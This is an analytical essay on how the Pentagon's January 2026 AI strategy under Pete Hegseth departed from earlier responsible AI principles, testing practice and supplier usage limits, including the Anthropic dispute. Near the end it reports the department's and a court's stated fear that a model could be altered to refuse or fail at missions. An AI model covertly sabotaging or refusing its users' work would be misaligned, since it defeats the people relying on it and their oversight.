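# How Pete Hegseth's AI policy departed from earlier Pentagon responsible AI commitments

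## What the Pentagon had committed to before Hegseth

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, signed a six-page memo setting out a new artificial intelligence strategy for the American military. In it he did not mention or repeal any of the Pentagon's earlier AI ethics documents, but he changed the department's definition of "responsible AI" and ordered officials to bring existing guidance into line. The size of the change depends on what the earlier documents required, what legal force they had and how much of them the department had carried out.

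The memo came from the Department of War (2026), which is what the Trump administration has called the Department of Defense since September 2025. The earlier commitments span two administrations. Mark Esper, defense secretary in Donald Trump's first term, adopted five AI Ethical Principles in February 2020. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary under Joe Biden, followed with a memo in 2021, a plan of work in 2022 and an adoption strategy in 2023.

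### Where the principles came from

In its first AI strategy, in 2018, the Pentagon promised to set out principles for using AI lawfully and ethically. Its leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee of outside advisers led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, to propose them. The board took 15 months. Its *AI Principles* describes two public listening sessions at universities and three expert roundtables, with guests who ranged from Turing Award winners and retired four-star generals to human rights lawyers and arms control activists. The board also received almost 200 pages of public comment. It tested the draft in a tabletop exercise and, in a classified session, against current intelligence on how armies might use AI.

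The board delivered its proposal in October 2019, and Esper adopted a reworded version four months later. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, presented the principles as Trump administration policy by tying them to the president's own AI initiative. It also quoted Esper's argument that the United States "must accelerate the adoption of AI". Both the ethical principles and the push for faster adoption therefore predate the Biden administration.

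### What the five principles ask

The principles cover combat and office work alike, and each is a single sentence.

Under the "Responsible" principle, personnel must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. A commander who acts on a software recommendation is therefore still responsible for the decision. The board had also wanted people to be responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, but Esper's version omitted that word.

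The "equitable" principle, whose wording matters for the later dispute, reads in full: "The Department will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities." Engineers meet this by finding and reducing errors that nobody designed in, such as an image classifier's poor performance on terrain missing from its training data. The principle does not mention race, sex, diversity or hiring, or require a model to give particular answers on social questions. Because it covers only unintended bias, designers can still build in differences they want, such as treating a tank differently from an ambulance. The board's draft was stricter in that it called on the department to "avoid" bias rather than minimize it, but it covered only bias that would inadvertently harm people, while the adopted text covers any unintended bias.

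"Traceable" is mostly about records and training. Engineers have to keep their methods, data sources and design documents so that others can audit them. The board had asked for "technical experts" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. Esper's text uses "relevant personnel" instead, which includes the people who operate a system as well as those who build it.

The "reliable" principle requires each AI capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must keep testing its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system is in service. If a commander uses a tool for a new purpose, the earlier tests do not cover that use. The rule suits a mine detector better than a general-purpose language model, which has no single defined use.

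Under the "governable" principle, engineers are supposed to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or switch off if they misbehave. The principle does not require a human to approve each action. A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, covers that question for weapons.

The commitments are hard to apply almost entirely because their adjectives are vague. Esper did not say how much judgment is "appropriate" for a logistics forecast or how much for a strike, and a program manager could not have worked it out from the text.

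### From principles to a toolkit

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the department's AI office at the time, was initially responsible for turning these principles into instructions. *AI Ethical Principles* (2020), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged that the work was at an early stage and that the office would need more authority and resources if the principles were to last.

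Hicks took it up on 26 May 2021. In a memo that the Department of Defense (2021) sent to its senior leaders, she reaffirmed the five principles almost word for word and applied them to AI "of any scale", in warfighting and in business systems. She then laid down six tenets for what she called Responsible AI:

- governance, meaning oversight structures in each part of the department and for the whole;
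- warfighter trust, through training and through test and evaluation that includes real-time monitoring and feedback from users;
- the product and acquisition lifecycle, with tools and guidance that follow a system from start to finish;
- requirements validation, so that responsible AI enters the formal specifications for new systems;
- an ecosystem of allies, universities and companies working to shared norms;
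- a workforce that understands the subject.

Hicks asked a working council of colonels and civilians of equal rank to draft a detailed plan. The council's members came from the military departments, the general counsel, the inspector general, the office for operational testing and about a dozen other offices. She wanted the final plan within 150 days, by October 2021, but signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in June 2022, about eight months late. By then the Joint AI Center and three other offices had merged into the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which took over the work. The Pathway divided the work into more than 60 lines of effort, according to the CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), and named an office to lead each.

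Traceability is an easy principle to follow through the system. Esper's principle called for auditable documentation, and Hicks's acquisition tenet called for tools that would cover a product's whole life. The Pathway required the CDAO to produce such tools. In November 2023, nearly four years after Esper's principle, the CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit, a public website that takes a project team through a series of assessments. The main one is called SHIELD, after the initials of its six steps, and the fifth step is "Log for Traceability". The team writes short factual descriptions of individual risks in the project, called statements of concern in the CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. It then plans how to reduce each risk and can return to the list as the product develops.

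Teams did not have to use the Toolkit, which the CDAO described as "a voluntary process". The accompanying guide to risk is a series of questions that the CDAO said are "not intended to serve as go/no-go criteria", and answering them does not give a system the authority to operate, the approval it needs to run on military networks. Yet the CDAO's undated web page *Responsible AI* makes a far stronger claim: "We do not develop or deploy AI capabilities unless they are aligned" with the principles. A voluntary questionnaire cannot guarantee that. Only an ordinary acquisition or testing review elsewhere in the department could have stopped a non-compliant system.

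Hicks believed that building ethics in early would let the department move faster because people would trust the technology. In the 2021 memo she wrote that a trusted ecosystem improves military capability and gives users confidence. Soldiers who distrust a tool will not use it, however quickly it arrives. Hicks later applied the argument to competition with China, which she intended to win "not in spite of our values, but because of them". *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) uses that line to open its case that responsible AI gives commanders assurance. When the CDAO extended the Toolkit to generative AI, its chief, Radha Plumb, similarly described turning rules into a toolkit as a way to deliver new capabilities rapidly.

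This argument seems right when distrust or late rework delays a system. It is less persuasive for the delays Hegseth targeted, which come from the review itself, because a team that has done its ethics work may still wait months for a certificate.

### The 2023 strategy and its own hurry

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) came out on 2 November 2023 and replaced both the AI strategy of 2018 and a data strategy of 2020. It has six goals:

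- improve the quality and availability of data;
- deliver useful tools to offices and fighting forces;
- strengthen governance and remove policy barriers;
- invest in computing infrastructure that different parts of the department can share;
- build partnerships with industry, universities and allies;
- hire, train and keep people with digital skills.

The strategy presents a pyramid of needs with good data at the base, analytics in the middle and Responsible AI at the top. It defines Responsible AI as the department's approach to designing, developing, deploying and using AI "in accordance with the DoD AI Ethical Principles while delivering better, faster insights". Under this definition, Responsible AI is the Pentagon's general approach to AI and covers both ethical compliance and performance. The strategy also calls sound testing and evaluation "imperative" for Responsible AI.

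Much of the remaining text is about going faster, so the Pentagon was already emphasizing speed before the January memo. Hicks's department wanted deployment speed "measured in hours or days, not months or years". It would put outcomes above processes, keep governance "minimally prescriptive" and encourage staff to "embrace risk and learn by doing". It would manage risk "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment".

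The two administrations differed over what counts as an obstacle. In 2023, the Department of Defense mainly proposed to lower barriers to sharing data, research and intelligence, and to speed up slow contracting. Its plan included test and evaluation, which Hegseth would later list among the "blockers". Testers would work in a continuous loop with developers and users, and a tool would get a route to wide adoption after "rigorous testing". In reforming policy, officials were to pursue agility while upholding lawful and ethical behavior and protecting privacy and civil liberties. In the pages on risk, the department recommitted its leaders to the Pathway and to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

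### Policy that a secretary can change

All of these documents are internal policy. A secretary or deputy secretary issued them, and a successor can amend, replace or withdraw them without asking Congress. Hicks, for example, used the 2023 strategy to supersede two earlier ones. The Defense Innovation Board anticipated this weakness, and the first of its 12 recommendations was that the department formalize the principles through official policy issuances "to ensure the lasting nature" of them.

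Officials said in 2020 that the principles build on the Constitution, Title 10 (the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces), treaties and the law of war. A secretary cannot cancel those by memo, and a military that dropped all five principles would still have to distinguish civilians from combatants. The principles themselves create no comparable legal duty to keep auditable records of training data or to minimize unintended bias in a personnel tool. Hegseth makes the same distinction between law and policy in the January memo, which gives a new board the power to waive "non-statutory requirements".

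Hegseth was also selective about which of his predecessors' policies to keep using. In the memo, he tells the services to maintain data catalogs as required by "Creating Data Advantage", a May 2021 memo from Hicks, but he doesn't mention the memo on responsible AI that she signed the same month.

### How much the department had done by early 2025

Before Hegseth, the Pentagon had committed to a good deal on paper, though most of those commitments came late. The Department of Defense (2024) began its examples of its leadership in responsible AI with the release of the principles, the Pathway and the Toolkit. These are publications, and they provide little evidence of what changed inside programs.

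Outside reviewers found that the Pentagon had not finished setting up the policies and lines of authority behind its AI commitments. The fullest account is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The office, known as the CDAO, was supposed to have a chartering directive, which sets an office's duties and authority, by June 2022. Two years later the directive was still a draft, as were the main AI policy instruction and the plan for carrying out the 2023 strategy. Officials blamed the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff. The CDAO and the department's chief information officer also disagreed about who was in charge of "digital infrastructure". The inspectors found that the new drafts dealt with only six of the more than 60 directives, memos and other authoritative documents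 that still formally belonged to the four offices merged into the CDAO in 2022.

John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy chief for policy, replied that his office already had working guidance for the strategy and denied that the lack of a traditional plan was holding it back. He conceded that the inspectors had "a credible claim" that the Pentagon might not be getting the full benefits of AI. Throughout, the inspectors complained that unclear policy was keeping the department from getting useful AI, and they did not accuse it of unethical AI. The CDAO finished both the plan and the chartering directive in late 2024, Federal News Network reported.

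The Pentagon had made less progress on rules for buying AI. In 2021 Hicks had asked for recommendations on acquisition within 120 days. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and no timeline for writing any. The department agreed to fix this, but in May 2025 GAO still rated the recommendation only partly addressed. The matching recommendations for the Army, Navy and Air Force also remained open, in part because the services were waiting for the department's guidance. This gap matters more than most because a purchase contract is where the Pentagon could bind a supplier to a principle such as traceability.

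The department did better on general planning. By the autumn of 2025 it had satisfied six of the seven recommendations in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), including ones on common terminology, performance measures and regular review of the strategy. The seventh concerned responsibilities for AI work. By August 2025 the CDAO had its charter but had not yet published the wider directive that would define the roles of the services and other defense organizations.

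In these reviews, the inspector general and GAO examined plans, roles and guidance, but did not check any fielded drone or targeting tool against the five principles. The reviews are therefore limited as evidence about ethics.

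## How the January 2026 memo redefined responsible AI and treated testing as a barrier

Hegseth took over an unfinished responsible AI program. The strategy that the Department of War issued on 9 January 2026 covers responsible AI in one paragraph, on the fifth of six pages. Most of the rest is about speed. In it, Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", including AI agents for battle management and GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to three million staff. His changes to testing are also in the pages on speed, so the paragraph on responsible AI covers only part of his break with earlier policy.

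### A new meaning for an old phrase

Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth ruled out two kinds of model. The Pentagon must not use models with ideological "tuning" that "interferes with their ability to provide objectively truthful responses". Developers tune every commercial chatbot, training it further to shape how it answers, so the ban depends on what counts as "ideological". Hegseth gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and "social ideology" as his targets. The Pentagon must also avoid models whose suppliers forbid lawful military uses.

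He then gave three orders:

- the CDAO must set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, by 9 April 2026, and make them a primary criterion for buying models;
- the under secretary for acquisition must put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days;
- the CDAO must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo.

The order on existing guidance has no deadline, but it could have the widest effect. The AI Ethical Principles, the Pathway and the Toolkit are all AI policy guidance, so the CDAO could use the order to rewrite any of them.

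Hegseth defined responsible AI in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas on 12 January, not in the memo. The department covered the speech in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hegseth said that, "effective immediately", the phrase means "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws governing" the department's work. In 2023 the Pentagon had defined it as building and using AI according to the five principles.

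The new definition suits chatbots better than weapons, because a chatbot makes statements that can be true or false and a drone's navigation software mostly doesn't. Software can be lawful, secure and truthful in testing and still have problems that the older principles covered, such as failing in fog or leaving no record from which investigators could work out why it failed.

### Is "equitable" the same as diversity policy?

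"Gone are the days of equitable AI, and other DEI and social justice infusions," Hegseth told the audience at SpaceX. He was treating "equitable," the second of Esper's principles, as diversity policy, but the principle requires only steps to minimize unintended bias.

An engineer who fixes an image classifier that fails on unfamiliar terrain follows the equitable principle and also makes the model more truthful, as Hegseth demands.

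Esper's principle and Hegseth's policy come closer to conflict when the errors concern people. A face-matching tool that misidentifies women more often than men also has an unintended bias, and fixing it makes the tool more accurate. Esper's principle never required developers to adjust a personnel tool so that it recommends equal shares of every group regardless of their records, which is closer to what Hegseth rejects.

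Hegseth's attack on the word "equitable" misdescribes the principle, which is different from DEI. A cautious program manager who heard the secretary denounce "equitable AI" could drop ordinary bias checks as well, though there is no public evidence that anyone has.

### Objectivity without a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers can write one fairly easily for factual questions, but much military analysis has no agreed answers to score against. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities", two matters on which competent analysts disagree.

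The missing definition matters in the case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Hegseth announced in the same speech that Grok would join GenAI.mil. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted the chatbot's reputation for a partisan and even Nazi slant. Outsiders cannot tell whether Grok or any rival would meet the new standard, because there is no public record of the CDAO issuing the benchmarks due in April.

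The nearest thing to them is a memo of 20 October 2026 from John Tenaglia, who heads contracting policy at the Pentagon. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo carried out White House policy set by Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" and by *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget director's instructions to all agencies. Under Trump's order, language models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Developers must not build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

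Tenaglia gave buyers three templates: one for choosing what a supplier must disclose, one for the call for bids and one for the contract. Compliance is mandatory, though each part of the department can adapt the wording. Buyers will therefore judge a model largely from its supplier's documents. A Lawfare analysis criticized the White House approach for letting suppliers evaluate themselves. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) points out that the White House guidance also excludes models used on national security systems. Many of the models closest to combat run on such systems.

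### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

In a passage headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. If he meant it that way, he was telling his staff to accept models that may not behave as intended.

I think he more likely meant agreement among offices. Elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for agreement with policy. He made the same remark at SpaceX while complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But a program manager could quote the sentence in support of either meaning.

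Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. A supplier that cannot meet the schedule is therefore at a disadvantage, though the order doesn't require every unit to switch to a new model by day 30. It also doesn't set separate schedules for weapons and office work.

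In the next passage, Hegseth calls for eliminating "blockers to data sharing", authorizations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. He ends the list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which puts test rules among the inhibiting policies, although read literally, he wants to remove obstacles to testing, just as he does with hiring. In the speech, he called barriers in these areas "operational risks" and said that "we are blowing up these barriers".

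He gave the job to a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly under the department's research chief. The board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, including those in the AI Ethical Principles and the Toolkit, and can refer other problems to the deputy secretary. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defense law for fiscal 2026. Some require the Pentagon to develop standards and frameworks for governing its AI, and the board cannot waive those duties.

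Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days is "an extraordinary pace" for a department that spent years building its testing frameworks. She also noted that Hegseth attached no compensating controls to the board's waivers. Such controls might include narrower permitted uses or closer monitoring when a test is skipped. No public record of the board's meetings or waivers has appeared, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has waived any tests.

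### One model, two routes

Suppose a company releases a new language model on 1 March, and an intelligence unit wants it to summarize surveillance reports.

Under the 2022 Pathway, the unit would start by writing down that use and including responsible AI in the requirements. Its project team would work through the Toolkit and log concerns, such as that the model might invent a sighting. Testers would try the model on sample reports. A security official would decide whether to authorize it on the unit's network, and after launch the team would monitor it and collect complaints. The Pathway set no deadline for these steps and did not require a team to complete every one before moving on. The Toolkit was voluntary, so a team in a hurry could skip it.

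Under the January memo, the deadline is 31 March. The CDAO would already have agreed with the supplier on delivery, and buyers would have checked the model's objectivity, if they had benchmarks. The unit could ask to rely on another office's security authorization, a practice called reciprocity that Hegseth wants to speed up. If a departmental test rule threatened the deadline, the unit's leaders could take the rule to the Barrier Removal Board, which would probably meet once before then. Analysts would then start using the model and report problems "within days".

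The same invented sighting could appear on either route, but testers on the older route have a better chance of finding it before an analyst relies on the summary. The analyst is more likely to be the one who finds it on the faster route. Relying on users to catch errors may be tolerable for summaries that someone checks, but it is much harder to defend for a tool that recommends targets.

A faster schedule doesn't have to mean weaker tests. In March 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a system that could keep "continuously assessing new models against mission-specific benchmarks as they are released", according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). With tests ready before a model arrives, 30 days might be enough for many uses. The request is good evidence that officials still want testing,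 though it doesn't show that they obtained such a system. *The 30-Day problem*, a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes another solution, in which the European Union sets strict rules for high-risk systems in advance and lets low-risk ones go ahead once they meet a basic standard.

### The five principles against the memo

Hegseth did not go through the principles himself. The table compares each with what he wrote in the memo and said at SpaceX.

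| Principle of 2020 | Hegseth in January 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible: people use judgment and answer for how they use AI | Wants "single accountable leaders" for projects, with monthly reports on speed; redefines "responsible AI" as truthful, secure and lawful | Reinterpreted |
| Equitable: minimize unintended bias | Rejects "equitable AI" in the speech; does not mention unintended bias in the memo | Reversed in the speech, omitted from the memo |
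| Traceable: auditable methods, data and documents | Requires data catalogs and interface documents so that others can plug in new parts; has nothing on auditing a model | Omitted |
| Reliable: defined uses, with testing throughout a system's life | Favors open-ended experiments and lets a board waive non-statutory test rules | Partly reversed |
| Governable: detect unintended behavior and be able to switch a system off | Has nothing on either | Omitted |

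Hegseth kept none of the five principles in its original form, although he kept the rule that AI use must be lawful. Any principle he left out remains policy until someone withdraws it.

I put the most weight on "reliable". The CDAO will now measure deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission effect, and future funding will depend mainly on the last two. An unreliable tool should eventually score badly on mission effect, but only after people have used it. The omission of "governable" is also odd in a memo that orders AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

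### How new was the hurry?

The Biden-era Pentagon also wanted commercial models, shared data and fewer barriers, but Hegseth added enforcement. He gave the services 30 days to hand over the data catalogs that Hicks had required since 2021, and any office that refuses the CDAO's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to the research chief.

Defense One found that the strategy has much in common with its 2023 predecessor, though with far more specific plans for adoption, and that it doesn't mention ethical use. The text supports both points. But Defense One goes too far in counting "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers", since neither is on Hegseth's list. *The New Iron Triangle*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the Pentagon is choosing speed and capability over reliability. It traces the emphasis on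 speed to 2023, when it finds only "a few references to responsibility". That understates the 2023 strategy's commitments, which called sound testing imperative and recommitted the department to all five principles.

In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) worry instead that competition leaves institutions with less patience for deep evaluation, so that AI systems come to shape how commanders see a situation before anyone has settled who is responsible for the result. Both are researchers at the Pentagon's National Defense University, but they were giving their personal views. They accept that AI can make forces faster and more effective. They want military doctrine to state where AI may inform or speed up a decision, and to keep responsibility with the commander. Their proposals wouldn't rule out rapid deployment, which makes them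 harder for the department to dismiss than a call to slow down.

The department argues that delay carries its own risks. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", and he told the SpaceX audience that its old approach assumes technology moves linearly, according to The Washington Times (2026). Emil Michael, the research chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Some outsiders agree about the urgency. The Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 commentary *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* said that adoption would decide the military AI race with China and called the choice between speed and responsible use a "false dichotomy".

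CDAO reports on its *Organization* web page that GenAI.mil reached one million users and nearly 40 million prompts in 2026. It also says that its drone project with Special Operations Command went from development to fielded use, with trained operators, in 90 days. These figures are evidence of fast adoption, but they are little evidence of how often GenAI.mil's answers were right or how the drones performed.

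### What became of the guidance and the staff

There is no public record that the CDAO finished its review of existing guidance or that anyone withdrew the five principles. In October 2026, GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that puts the principles into practice. It also recorded Hegseth's new definition of the term, so two definitions were in use nine months after the speech. CDAO officials told GAO that they planned to write new AI policy or adjust existing policy.

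Parts of the older approach survive in the CDAO's routine guidance. In August 2026, the CDAO still asked teams, on a web page about AI readiness, whether their models met mission-critical standards for "performance, robustness, and auditability", and it listed a resource on responsible use. On the page about its organization, the CDAO promises "secure and responsible" systems but does not mention the principles.

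The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which was supposed to carry the work forward, had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and GAO judged it unlikely to fill the rest, NPR reported. Some of the neglect predates Hegseth. According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings on the small blog Bot Mutiny, the department's working council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, under Biden, and resumed in August 2025, under Hegseth. The summary also lists 29 of the Pathway's 64 tasks as incomplete in April 2026.

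GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with Hicks's six tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. GAO also did not show that the January memo caused the gaps. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were only ever "a memo" and "not a department instruction". The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage, but by 22 October it had done neither.

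### Cuts at the operational test office

Hegseth had moved against independent testing well before the memo. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports on whether they work. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to drop "non-statutory or redundant functions". He later made the same distinction between law and policy for the Barrier Removal Board.

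Hegseth cut the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing recovered to 45 by September 2025. The office closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies but added units for cyber and space. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said the changes would improve "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". Later that year he said of weapons buying in general, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

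The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the drop had routine causes, such as finished tests and canceled programs. But in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff said that they each had more programs, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify a case of this happening.

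The cuts affect AI mainly when it is part of a weapon, since the office was never responsible for approving chatbots on GenAI.mil. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, nevertheless saw them as a signal of "much faster AI adoption without the rigorous processes that have existed since the 1980s". Her concern is strongest for weapons that the services develop through the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track buying route. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, and its staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law requires for other weapons.

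## Who may limit military use of a model: the "any lawful use" rule

The "any lawful use" language that Hegseth ordered in the January memo targets suppliers' usage policies, which list things customers may not do with a product. A company can write such limits into a contract, but under the new language a supplier may not forbid a military use that the law allows. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had until 8 July 2026 to put the language into every contract for AI services.

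The "any lawful use" clause did not break an earlier promise, because Esper's principles and Hicks's tenets were rules for the department's own staff and gave suppliers no veto. The clause is in tension with the "reliable" principle, though, because it does not define specific uses. To follow that principle, the department would have to define and test each use itself.

### What the Pentagon has issued

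The Pentagon has not published a standard clause. Tenaglia's October templates, as Harper describes them, do not cover permitted uses. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the under secretary met the July deadline, or whether every supplier agreed to the same wording.

The evidence that suppliers accepted the idea is better. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had agreed to "any lawful use" on classified networks, according to NCT, a small news site relaying The Guardian. Other accounts add Oracle.

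Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was one of four AI developers that signed prototype contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The others were Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of this paperwork, much of it redacted, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Anthropic's original contract had no "all lawful use" clause. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls such explicit language atypical in defense contracts.

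The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a similar clause that gave the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA left that phrase undefined, as the law firm Thompson Hine points out. In June 2026 GSA proposed a new version that pulls back from that license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

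### Law, department policy and usage policy

Before the memo, the law, the department's own policy, and the supplier's usage policy could each block a military use of a commercial model. The "any lawful use" clause removes only the supplier's restrictions. Hegseth separately ordered the CDAO to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo, which concerns department policy. That order doesn't cover rules that apply to every tool, such as those on intelligence about Americans, but officials can revise those in other ways.

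Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys commercial records on several million Americans, including phone locations, card purchases and search histories. Each record reveals little on its own, but analysts want a language model to combine them into a profile of each person, showing where they worship, which doctors they see and which protests they attend.

| Filter | Who can change it | Before the memo, under Anthropic's terms | After the memo, under "any lawful use" |
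|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress, and the courts by interpretation | Appears to allow much of it, since agencies can buy data that companies sell openly | The same |
| Department policy | Mainly the department | May require a defined intelligence purpose and limit what analysts keep | The same until officials rewrite it |
| Usage policy | The supplier | Forbids it as mass surveillance of Americans | Cannot forbid it |

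In this example only the supplier's filter clearly stops the project. Without it, the outcome depends mostly on the department's own rules.

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has run such a project, but its contract talks with Anthropic reportedly broke down over this kind of data. thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* quotes a press account in which Anthropic's leaders told Hegseth's team that analyzing bulk data on Americans went too far. In a news article that Techyes reposted, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the Pentagon "has not asked us to support that type of collection or analysis". Both accounts could be true, since they concern different companies.

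### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers. It kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court's account as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both bans went further than the Pentagon's ethical principles, which do not mention domestic surveillance or require a human to approve each strike.

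On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth declared on social media that the company was a supply chain risk, and on 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

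Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the dispute had taught the department that it cannot leave the military's rules "in the hands of one private company". His argument had some merit at the time, because Claude was the only such model running on classified networks. The department also argued that the supplier was a risk, because a company that objected to a mission might change its model to fail or refuse, and soldiers might find out only when they needed it.

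Hegseth's measures went well beyond dropping Anthropic as a supplier, and the company challenged them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticizing its position. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, reports that she blocked the wider blacklist, which required federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and barred military contractors from doing even unrelated business with it. She left the Pentagon free to choose another model.

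On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a separate designation under a 2018 law on procurement security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

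Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the judges relied on a dictionary to define key terms, although Congress's own words point to different threats. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panels that had sided with the executive. No decision on the petition was public by early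 December.

Neither case will settle who should limit the military's use of AI. Anthropic is challenging the penalty for refusing the "any lawful use" rule, and even Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to reject a supplier because of that supplier's usage policy.

Replacing Claude took longer than the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had suggested. In September, officials expected to move all classified work to other suppliers by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 26 October, it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate substitute, according to Toh and Mullins (2026) in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*.

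### What OpenAI's contract relies on

OpenAI reached a deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic wanted to ban these uses whether or not the government considered them legal. OpenAI instead allows "all lawful purposes" and relies on existing law and Pentagon policy to rule out those two uses. Neither company has released its full contract.

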